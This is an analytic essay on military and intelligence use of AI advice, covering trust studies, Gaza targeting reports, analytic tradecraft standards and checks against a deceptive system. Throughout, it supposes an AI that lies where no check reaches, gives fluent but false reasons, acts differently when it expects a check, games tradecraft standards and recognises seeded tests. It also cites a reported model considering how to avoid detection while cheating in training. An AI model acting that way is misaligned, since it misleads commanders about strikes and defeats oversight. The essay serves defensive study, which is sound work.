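A wrong report in the sample may be an honest mistake. An agency could get some evidence about intent by telling the system, before it writes each of a randomly chosen half of its reports, that the report will be checked, and then secretly checking some of the others. Random choice makes the two groups about equally difficult, so honest mistakes should be about equally common in both. If the system is wrong in 4% of 200 announced checks and 12% of 200 unannounced ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The system may have worked harder when it expected a check, but either way its record on announced checks overstates its accuracy when it doesn't expect one.

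This comparison covers only reports that someone can check. If the system can recognise a clearing that no patrol or drone will reach, it can lie about that one and be honest about all the others.

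## How military personnel respond to AI advice that comes with explanations

Nearly everyone in the experiments so far was a civilian judging headlines, exam questions or driving routes. Officers who approve strikes train to make decisions under pressure, and their mistakes can kill people. Scholars of law and ethics often predict that automation bias will lead these officers to approve an AI's advice without scrutiny. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) objects that these predictions rarely rest on evidence. They also leave out algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to distrust a machine's advice, which other research has found where the stakes are high.

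### A replica of a targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky tested the prediction on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system used in targeting, and in two experiments asked participants whether to approve simulated strikes. Information about the target came from either the AI system or human intelligence officers. In the University of Haifa's description of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the team wondered whether personnel would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer people because AI has limits and it is unclear who answers for its errors.

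The personnel approved strikes more readily when the information came from human officers than when it came from AI, especially when the strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information eliminated this gap and that the team found no evidence of automation bias. Neither Shereshevsky's summary nor the paper's abstract gives the size of the gap, so it is hard to tell how much the source of the information mattered.

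The explanation seems to have been fairly simple. A reader discussing the paper's figures under the blog post *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) said that the strike scenarios in the second experiment came with three points of source data. If so, the explanation gave facts about the target, like the axle count, spacing and call sign in the missile report, but not how the system reached its recommendation. A deceiver can write three such facts as easily as an honest system can. Another reader, who had worked with analysts, pointed out that seeing some of a system's inputs doesn't show whether it has withheld others.

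The gap may have closed because personnel approved more of the AI's strikes once they saw the data, or because they approved fewer of the human officers' strikes once they saw how weak the evidence was. If only the second experiment included the data, some other difference between the two experiments may also explain the change.

Even if the data did make people more willing to follow the AI, that wouldn't show that they had become better at telling good advice from bad. If officers approved 60 of 100 recommended strikes instead of 50, the extra ten could all be on real military targets or all on civilians whom the system had misidentified.

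The abstract also says that explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations. More thought helps officers catch an error only if the information they have contains some sign of it. To find out whether explanations help officers recognise deception, researchers would have to make some of the source data false or misleading and see whether officers rejected the strikes based on it more often. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions changing the data in this way.

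The finding about automation bias compares officers' trust in AI with their trust in human sources, so it doesn't show whether they trust AI too much. Suppose officers approve 70% of the strikes an AI recommends and 80% of those human officers recommend, when a careful check would support only 40% of either. By this measure they are averse to the algorithm, but they still approve far too many of its strikes. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations, and suggests that future work look for the conditions under which people rely on AI more or less.

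In an earlier controlled study published by the National Intelligence University (2023), which trains US intelligence staff, experienced professionals were more accurate at cognitive tasks when their AI agent gave more explainable recommendations. But the agent recommended settings for the software's user interface, and a professional can try out a setting to see whether it helps. An analyst can't do that with a claim that a missile unit is in a clearing.

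### Identifying aircraft at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public, in a study that included deliberately wrong advice. The members of the public came from nine countries, were all aged 25 or under, and had all attended university.

Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of the timed rounds, after participants answered, an AI or a human analyst recommended an answer that was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their own. The adviser gave its answer and a line about how much testing it had undergone, but no reasons.

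| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer ("automation bias") | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right ("algorithm aversion") | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Switched, when adviser had "extensive testing" | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Switched, when adviser was "still undergoing testing" | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The second and third rows cover the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, while the last two rows include human advisers as well.

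Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time and the public did so 18.2% of the time, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. This is good evidence that the cadets didn't accept the AI's advice blindly.

The result is weaker evidence that cadets are good at recognising bad advice in general. They were also much better at identifying aircraft, while the public did barely better than guessing in the practice rounds. Someone who can see that the tail is the wrong shape can reject the advice without judging the adviser. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers controlled for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The researchers also left the harder rounds out of this analysis, because one of the three features was hidden and participants couldn't verify the advice.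 Those rounds are the closest to the analyst's problem with the clearing.

The aversion figures are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following the AI only if they switched to its answer. They say they analyzed only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the numbers of rounds they report (1,592 for the public and 516 for cadets) are about what one would expect if they had included every easier round with AI advice. In that case, a cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as averse to algorithms. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

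Aversion to AI advice can be as dangerous as blind acceptance. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Their main evidence for better calibration, meaning trust that matches how reliable the adviser is, is in the last two rows of the table. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still being tested, while the public hardly distinguished between them. Asking about testing is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it couldn't have made anyone more accurate. The cadets also had no way to check it. A dishonest vendor could claim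 that its system was extensively tested, and cadets who respond to that description would trust the system more.

The two groups differed in many ways besides military training. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. About 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public, and the cadets scored much higher on knowledge of AI. The researchers didn't train anyone and then measure the effect, though Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* presents the result as good news about training. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

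### An adviser that changed its mind

Identifying aircraft is a task with right answers, but commanders also have to decide how many lives to risk and whose. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 US military cadets spent three months in a command-and-control simulation with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

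Afterwards, each cadet chose among five ways to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The adviser then recommended in writing that the cadet minimise total deaths, which meant accepting more civilian deaths, and the cadet chose again. Finally, the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths even though more soldiers would die, and the cadet chose a third time.

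After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The robot persuaded 49% of the cadets it advised and the human persuaded 48%, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be around 25 percentage points in either direction. When the adviser reversed its position, 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again.

The researchers call this a "moral rebound", in which people return to their own values after a temporary influence. That fits the 16 of the 30 cadets who went back to exactly their first choice. But about a third of all the cadets finished more protective of civilians than they started, and only one finished less protective. The second recommendation seems to have persuaded some of them, because merely freeing them from the first would have given them no reason to go past their starting point.

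Some cadets said they distrusted the robot. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet the robot swayed about as many people as the human did, so an adviser can influence a group whose members express little faith in it. The cadets rarely said they were deferring to either adviser. They mostly justified their answers by counting lives or by arguing that soldiers accept risks that civilians don't.

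These results concern persuasion. They can't show whether cadets could recognise a dishonest adviser, because neither recommendation was false and the researchers kept the content the same for everyone. The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answer because being asked again suggested they should reconsider.

### What senior officers say would earn their trust

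*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The military draws its generals and admirals from this group, so these officers are closer than cadets to deciding which systems an army uses. In October 2023, each officer rated nine imaginary cases in which the US Army used a new AI technology in a large war. The cases varied in the technology's platform, purpose, precision, autonomy and regulation, the civilian casualties, the number of friendly soldiers saved, the contribution to the mission, and which other country had adopted the technology.

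Lushenko measured trust on a scale from 0 to 1. Civilian casualties had the largest effect, and the highest level lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by about 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with partial human control. Neither the platform nor adoption by China or Russia made a clear difference. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% for any strike system with no human to hold accountable.

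These are sensible things to care about, and Lushenko takes them as evidence that military personnel don't defer to machines uncritically. But the officers were rating descriptions that included how precise each system was and how many civilians it had killed. An officer considering a real recommendation has to estimate the precision and the likely casualties, often from information that the system or its vendor supplies. Even an officer who cares about civilian deaths can still be misled by an explanation that understates them.

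The survey's nine features did not include whether the AI explained itself, so the survey provides no direct evidence about explanations. It is also less relevant to strategic advice than its title suggests, because the scenario describes a technology that military forces use in battle, sometimes for strikes or relaying communications. However, Lushenko argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war.

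### Twenty seconds per target

In these experiments, military personnel were cautious about AI, at least when they had time to think or could see the answer for themselves. Reports from Gaza describe far less caution. In a passage of *Black Box Warfare* that a reader quoted under Schneier's post, Shandler and colleagues write that Lavender, an Israeli system that recommends suspected combatants as targets, identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. They cite reports that operators came to trust it so much that many approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

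Approving 37,000 targets would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each. Nobody could check a phone record, a photograph and an address in 20 seconds, so approving targets at that speed would mean relying on the system's output for nearly everything.

The reports are disputed. Kahn and colleagues, citing later coverage by The Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. They think Lavender's use instead reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. In The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, the Israeli military also attributes targeting decisions to people. By contrast, Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI produced targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombardment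 look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

Even if the reports are broadly right, the experiments could be too. Shandler and colleagues compared approval of AI recommendations with approval of human ones. The Gaza reports describe how quickly people approved the AI's recommendations, but don't compare them with human ones. Officers could trust a human colleague slightly more than Lavender and still approve recommendations from either within seconds.

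Time pressure may account for some of the difference. To illustrate the change in scale, Shereshevsky compares a traditional process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 in a day. Checking 50 targets for half an hour each would take 25 hours, so a single officer would fall behind on the first day. Wars since then have moved faster. Georgia Tech (2026) cites a Washington Post report that US forces, with help from AI, struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Admiral Brad Cooper has said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI turns processes that took hours or days into seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). Critics at a Washington hearing doubted that human checking could keep up (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting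 may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Time pressure alone doesn't make people accept bad advice, though. The West Point cadets had at most 10 seconds to identify each aircraft, and they still rejected most of the AI's wrong answers. Ten seconds was enough to compare a wing with a picture. A short deadline is much more dangerous when checking the advice takes half an hour.

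Orders and procedures could matter more than personnel's attitudes to AI. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute, argues that the effect of an AI system ultimately depends on the military's operating procedures, including how certain a target's identification must be. If commanders accept 70% certainty, an operator who approves a target at 70% is following the rules, even if that operator distrusts algorithms. Similarly, if procedures require personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues would attribute the resulting errors to the organisation rather than to an individual's automation bias.

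Participants may also behave more carefully because they know researchers are watching. A commenter on Schneier's post raised this possibility about the Israeli experiments. Being watched could easily lower approval of strikes overall, but it is less likely to distort the comparison between AI and human sources, since both groups knew they were in a study. It would create a gap between the groups only if it made people more careful about AI in particular. That is possible, because AI targeting in Gaza was already controversial and participants may have guessed what the researchers were interested in.

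More realistic simulations provide some evidence that this caution also appears outside surveys. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments that monitored people's behaviour as they made moral decisions about lethal force with information from an AI tool. The participants' behaviour suggests that people may sometimes give this information no consideration, contrary to what most researchers in the field assume. However, these were still simulations, so no lives depended on the participants' choices.

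A strike scenario in an experiment also lacks the history behind a real decision. An operator who has used a system for months may have stopped checking because earlier targets seemed right, even if nobody confirmed them. Anger may also affect the decision. Participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, according to the reader who discussed the paper's figures. Such feelings are probably stronger in the first weeks of a war than during a survey.

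The source data in *Black Box Warfare* could do harm under time pressure. An officer with 20 seconds can read three facts about a target but can't check any of them. If reading them makes the officer as willing to approve a strike recommended by the AI as one recommended by a human colleague, the officer has become less cautious without verifying anything, and this will happen whether the facts are true or invented.

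## Designing explained AI advice for commanders and intelligence analysts

An officer with 20 seconds per target can't do any of the checks that made explanations useful in experiments, so someone has to arrange those checks before the advice arrives. That person also has to plan for problems that most experiments leave out: the enemy plants evidence, many sources are secret, and the truth may emerge years later or never.

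### What war does to each cue

Checking an AI's citations is less useful when the enemy may have planted the evidence. If the enemy parks dummy launchers at the right spacing and broadcasts the missile brigade's call sign from a nearby van, every citation in the report will pass a check. Suppose the analyst thinks a missile unit and a bridge-laying company are equally likely, and that the launchers, their spacing and the call sign appear together at 60% of missile sites and 5% of bridging sites. Seeing all three clues then raises the probability of a missile unit to 92%. If the analyst also allows a 10% chance that the site is a decoy, and decoys show all three clues 90% of the time, the probability falls to 71%. More clues of the same kind wouldn't help much, because a competent enemy would fake those too.

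The enemy can also attack the software. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that spoofing and hacking can produce errors that operators can't detect, and that militaries must always expect such attacks in a conflict. It adds that an enemy's deliberately unpredictable behaviour can quickly make training data obsolete. A system's stated confidence would then become unreliable, because it would reflect how well the system did before the enemy changed tactics. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton thesis, describes a system built to follow world events on X, formerly Twitter. The system showed weaknesses in handling adversarial content and producing analysis.

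Secrecy stops some analysts from checking statements they could otherwise verify. An analyst without clearance to see an intercept has to take the call sign on trust, however precisely the report cites it. Time pressure makes completeness the hardest quality to check, since finding what a report left out takes longer than reading what it contains. Delays in learning whether reports were right make a system's track record less informative. If only five of a system's 200 reports are ever checked against events, a system that is right 80% of the time has about a one in three chance of being right on all five.

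### An official definition of a good explanation

US intelligence agencies already have a written standard for what a good analytic report contains. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, sets it out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). It followed a 2004 law that Congress passed after a faulty intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The directive lists nine "tradecraft standards", and six of them bear directly on whether a reader can trust a report's reasons:

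| Standard | What a deceptive system could write | What would expose it to a check |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the sources and their credibility | A confident description of each source | A record number that the reader can look up |
| Express uncertainty | "Very likely", with a sensible reason | A record of how often "very likely" was right |
| Separate evidence from assumptions and judgments | Tidy labels on each sentence | The intercept's exact words beside the original |
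| Analyse alternatives | A weak rival, such as a logging convoy | Observations that would favour the rival |
| Argue clearly and logically | Almost all of it | Contrary evidence found by somebody else |
| Explain any change from earlier analysis | A plausible reason for the change | The earlier reports, in an archive the system can't edit |

The other three standards cover relevance to the reader, accuracy and the use of visuals. A fluent system can easily produce a relevant report with clear maps, but nobody can assess the report's accuracy until the truth is known.

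Directive 203 defines its terms for uncertainty unusually precisely. "Likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, "very likely" means 80% to 95%, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. These definitions prevent an analyst from claiming later that "likely" meant something weaker. They also make a false probability easier to score if the truth becomes known.

The directive's most useful requirement for catching a deceiver may be that reports identify, where appropriate, indicators that would change a judgment if detected. The missile report might state that if the unit is a missile unit, a fuel truck should arrive within 48 hours, but if it is a bridging company, it should move towards the river. This commits the system to a prediction that a later satellite pass can contradict. A deceiver would prefer an indicator that fits both readings, such as "continued activity in the area", so reviewers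 should reject such indicators.

Directive 203 also lists "possible denial and deception" among the factors that affect a source's quality. To address this, a report could assess how hard each of the three clues would have been for the enemy to stage. That would be more useful than a stock sentence about the enemy's use of decoys, which could also satisfy the directive.

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, the US government intelligence analyst McMahon (2024) worked out what an AI tool would need to do to meet two of the nine standards, those on alternatives and on separating evidence from judgment. The tool must cite original documents so that the analyst can recreate its findings, and mark which words come directly from those documents. It must also be able to report facts without characterising them. If a surveillance team saw a suspected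 spy run red lights and drive the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool should report those details rather than just say that the suspect drove "evasively". In the missile report, this would mean writing "six vehicles parked 50 metres apart" rather than "six vehicles in firing formation".

McMahon also wants the tool to change its assumptions when the evidence changes. For example, if a later report shows that someone else was driving the suspect's car, the tool should revise its conclusion. An analyst could test this by telling the system that the call sign came from a different valley and checking whether its "very likely" judgment changes. The tool should also explain why each alternative is less persuasive and where it is weak.

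McMahon thinks AI tools may well be able to meet these standards, which helps if the tool is honest. But many of the requirements concern the form of the report, and a system can follow the format while omitting the bridge sections. Citations and exact quotations are the main exceptions, because they direct the analyst to material outside the report.

The standards could also become a target. Directive 203 makes them the core criteria when agencies grade their own reports. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, quotes the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, who said that AI "co-workers" would within a couple of years help draft key judgments and "compare drafts against tradecraft standards". If the same model writes the draft and compares it with the standards, it can revise any weak-looking passage before a person sees it. An opinion piece in The Cipher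 Brief already warns that tradecraft could become a performative exercise among human analysts, and a model can produce the same appearance of rigor with much less effort.

### What current rules require

Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), extends these standards to AI. Where relevant, agencies must design and deploy AI so that staff can comply with Directive 203. They must keep data traceable from a system's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable", audit their systems, and let staff challenge and reject AI recommendations. Staff remain accountable for any analysis that draws on AI.

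Agencies must also tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless operational or security concerns prevent it. That exception could matter because readers in an earlier experiment judged flawed arguments more favourably when the arguments were labelled as human-written. The directive's policy provisions don't separately require an AI system to explain its advice. The closest provision is traceability, which would let an analyst follow the call sign back to an intercept but wouldn't show how much that evidence influenced the conclusion.

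Directive 505 takes its minimum risk-management practices from National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in 2024. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance" and ordered agencies to update their policies to match the new one. The directive also cites other legal authorities, so the rescission doesn't necessarily void it, but its risk rules probably need rewriting.

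The new memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and none of its definitions of these four terms involves giving reasons. The published text never mentions explanations, though the memorandum also provides for a classified annex. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, describes the approach as bringing testing in-house. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden policy than change, particularly in keeping commanders accountable.

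Testing is a reasonable substitute for explanations if a system behaves the same way in tests and in use. But it can't establish that a particular report is honest, and a commander accountable for a strike has to decide whether to trust the specific report behind it.

Wood (2024) writes in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons includes explainability as a relevant factor. The White House ordered an update of that directive by early September 2026. NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists "explainability and traceability" among its principles of responsible use, and the UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy calls for the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. These principles are so broad that an agency could claim to meet them with a well-written but unfaithful justification.

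### Whether a commander needs an explanation

Wood thinks militaries overrate explanations. Explanations help engineers design a system and find out why it went wrong, but the soldier who uses it mainly needs to know when it will work and when it won't. Many autonomous weapons with little or no AI have been in service for decades, and their users didn't need to be programmers. Wood compares human-AI teams to teams of people and animals in combat, where a handler can learn to predict an animal without fully understanding its behaviour. Explanations may even do harm by making a system seem safer to rely on than it is.

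Wood's argument is persuasive for a weapon whose behaviour people can watch repeatedly in training. Analysts get much less of that practice because they seldom learn the outcome. Wood also assumes that the people who develop and deploy military AI are trying to act in good faith, so an analyst can't use the argument to decide what to do about a dishonest vendor or a system that an enemy has altered.

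Another objection is that the best advice may be impossible to understand. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) recalls the 1863 Vicksburg campaign, in which General Grant marched an army deep into enemy territory without a supply line. General Sherman expected disaster, but the plan worked. Hill and Blair expect AI to propose strategies that look equally reckless to commanders, because more original plans will be harder to understand. If commanders ask for reasons, the system may give them a comforting story, like a parent who explains Christmas presents with Santa Claus.

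One proposal is to check the plan instead of the explanation. Artillery crews fire only when independently calculated firing solutions match within a set tolerance. Similarly, several independently developed AI systems would analyse the same problem, and a recommendation would reach the commander only if they agreed. If they disagreed, a person would investigate.

This would help with many problems, but it seems least suited to the plans that Hill and Blair care about most. If one system proposes a plan as brilliant as the Vicksburg campaign and the others propose something ordinary, their disagreement means the brilliant plan goes to a person who, according to Hill and Blair, can't understand it. Artillery crews also calculate their answer from well-understood physics and can see where the shell lands, whereas commanders can't test a campaign before fighting it.

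Even a baffling strategy usually depends on ordinary facts. A plan like Grant's would assume that the army can feed itself from the countryside and that two enemy forces won't combine in time. A commander who can't judge the plan as a whole can still send scouts to check whether the farms have enough food. So it seems worth asking an AI for the facts its plan depends on, even if its argument for the plan is worthless.

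Commanders also have a legal reason to want those facts. As the ICRC describes international humanitarian law, people must decide whether an attack is lawful, including whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. They can't transfer that responsibility to a machine. If they rely solely on one system's output to decide whether a target is lawful, they are unlikely to meet their duty to assess the available information. The ICRC wants users to be able to understand and challenge the output, and to have enough time to do so.

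A commander who receives only "strike the clearing" can't make that judgment without knowing what is thought to be there, who lives nearby and how strong the evidence is. The commander needs a justification with checkable facts, while Wood's engineers need a faithful explanation, and a vendor that offers one fluent text for both may meet neither need.

### An adviser with a security clearance

Graves suggests treating an AI system the way counterintelligence officers treat a trusted employee. A system that reads secret reports and helps decide what they mean has an insider's access, even if it has no humanlike motive. Graves compares it to Kim Philby, who spied for the Soviet Union while running the anti-Soviet section of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. Philby could steal secrets, but he could also see what the service suspected and what it doubted. An AI that selects and summarises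 reports is similarly close to the point where information becomes a judgment.

Asking an AI to justify its report has the same weakness as questioning a spy about his loyalty, because either can give the answer the questioner wants to hear. Aldrich Ames, who betrayed the CIA to Moscow, passed polygraph tests. Robert Hanssen spied from inside the FBI's counterintelligence division, and the FBI identified him only after it obtained evidence from a Russian source. Counterintelligence officers therefore look for evidence that the suspect doesn't control, such as bank records in Ames's case.

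Graves proposes that an AI counterintelligence officer ask which systems used which data, which reports they influenced, and whether the systems behave differently when the stakes are high. Agencies would periodically vet each model again, as they do with cleared staff, and would also inspect the model's internal activity. Graves describes an Anthropic test in which a tool that translates activations into words suggested that Claude Mythos Preview was considering how to avoid detection while it cheated on a training task. Such a translation can also be wrong, but the model doesn't write it for the reader, as it does its explanations.

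The comparison has limits. Graves points out that an agency can pause a model, copy it and test its behaviour at scale, which it could never do with Philby. But a single compromised model might serve every analyst in the agency. Graves also reserves counterintelligence for cases where a trusted system may be shaping what the agency believes, and treats an ordinary invented answer as an accuracy problem. That distinction makes sense for organising an agency, but an analyst who finds one false call sign may not know which office to report it to.

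### The missile report, step by step

Suppose the six vehicles are bridge-laying trucks, and an enemy has tampered with the system so that it reports missile units in this district. The report cites the axles, the spacing and a real intercept that contains the brigade's call sign. It rates a missile unit as "very likely" and omits the bridge sections. An agency can use six checks, each of which has a drawback.

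The analyst first looks at the original images, without the report, and records a judgment: "heavy vehicles, perhaps engineers, 40% chance of a missile unit". The gap between 40% and the report's "very likely" then needs explaining. If the analyst had started from the AI's summary, the choice of images might have hidden the problem. Analysts can still be persuaded after recording a judgment, since people in several of the earlier experiments also answered first and then switched. As of 2023, the US agency that analyses satellite imagery was taking in 70,000 new data points per second, according to The Cipher Brief. Because this check takes time, analysts can do it only for important reports or for a sample.

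Next, the analyst opens the links to the evidence, which is in a database that the system can read but not alter. The intercept exists and contains the call sign, so a quick check would pass. But the transmission came from forty kilometres away, according to location data that the analyst isn't cleared to see. A colleague who is cleared looks up the data and answers only the question "Did it come from this clearing?" This protects the source, but the analyst has to wait an hour. The agency also has to maintain the links, including those to outside material. ODNI set citation standards for open-source and commercial information, including AI-powered services, according to Federal News Network.

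Links don't reveal the bridge sections, because the report never mentions them. A checker built by another developer might reveal them. It receives the images and the intercept but not the first system's report, so persuasive writing can't influence it. It answers "bridge-laying trucks". Because the two systems disagree, the case goes to a person.

The review time a checker adds depends on how often the two systems disagree. Suppose each is wrong 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 reports, they would disagree on 180, which would take 90 hours to review at half an hour each. The systems would agree on the other 820, and only ten of those, or about 1.2%, would be wrong.

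Decoys would spoil that result. If 50 of the 1,000 clearings contained dummies good enough to fool both systems, about 7% of the reports they agreed on would be wrong. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Pfaff (2026) recommends using several models together with human judgment so that the models don't all push analysts towards the same answer. Buying models from different companies isn't enough if they all learned what a launcher looks like from the same photographs.

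The agency then requires a third system to argue against the report by making one case for the most likely rival explanation and another for deliberate deception. For the rival explanation, it cites the bridge sections in the original image. For deception, it proposes that the vehicles are inflatable dummies. A thermal image can test this because a dummy has no engine heat, although an expensive one may contain a heater. The analyst uses both cases only as a list of things to look up, which still takes time.

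The agency also replaces the system's "very likely" with a figure based on results. Patrols have visited 200 sites, and the system was right about 150 of them, or 75%. Under Directive 203, that is "likely", one step lower. Only 20 of those sites were forest clearings, and the system was right about 15. That is also 75%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. This range overlaps three of the directive's categories, from "roughly even chance" to "very likely". An honest label would include the range, even though commanders may find it unhelpful. If the enemy has changed its vehicles since those visits, even this range is too optimistic.

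None of these checks shows whether the system has been tampered with, so the agency also runs seeded test cases. During the previous month, it slipped 50 clearings with known answers into the system's normal work, five from each of ten districts. The system was wrong about three of the five from this district and four of the other 45. The high error rate in this district is a reason to investigate. If the agency had looked only at the total, it would probably have missed the tampering, because seven errors in 50 might look like ordinary mistakes.

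The agency can test its analysts the same way. If it adds 50 false reports to their queue and they accept 30, their review stops only 40% of such reports. The agency must withdraw every false report before anyone acts on it, because acting on one in wartime is a serious risk. Seeded cases also have to look current, because a model may recognise a test. Graves recounts that in Anthropic's safety tests, the tool for translating activations suggested that two Claude models more often believed they were being tested than said so in their answers.

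Some of this work happens before the report arrives. The times below are only illustrative, but they show what a commander gives up by deciding quickly:

| Check | Work in advance | Time once the report arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's own judgment | None | 10 minutes |
| Links to evidence | Build a database the system can't alter | 5 minutes, or an hour for secret sources |
| Separately built checker | Buy and vet a second system | Seconds if they agree, 30 minutes if not |
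| Opposing case | Set up a rival with access to the images | 10 minutes |
| Measured confidence | Visit sites and record the results | None |
| Seeded test cases | Prepare cases with known answers | None |

An analyst who has ten minutes would probably do best to open the link that matters most to the conclusion, but one who has 20 seconds can use only the advance work and the checker's answer. If the measured accuracy is too low to justify a strike, a person's 20-second approval does not make the report more reliable, and the remaining option is to wait. The ICRC notes that slowing down, which soldiers call "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties, although the vehicles may drive away in the meantime.

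The agency should also keep a record of the analyst's first judgment, the system's version and instructions, the sources it used and every later change. Pfaff recommends audit logs and reviews of cases where AI-derived judgments led to mistakes. If a defector reveals three years later that the clearing held only bridging trucks, these records would let the agency find the other reports the same system influenced. Graves compares this search to the damage assessment that follows the discovery of a spy. Even if a software company repairs its model, only the government can find out which decisions relied on the model's output.
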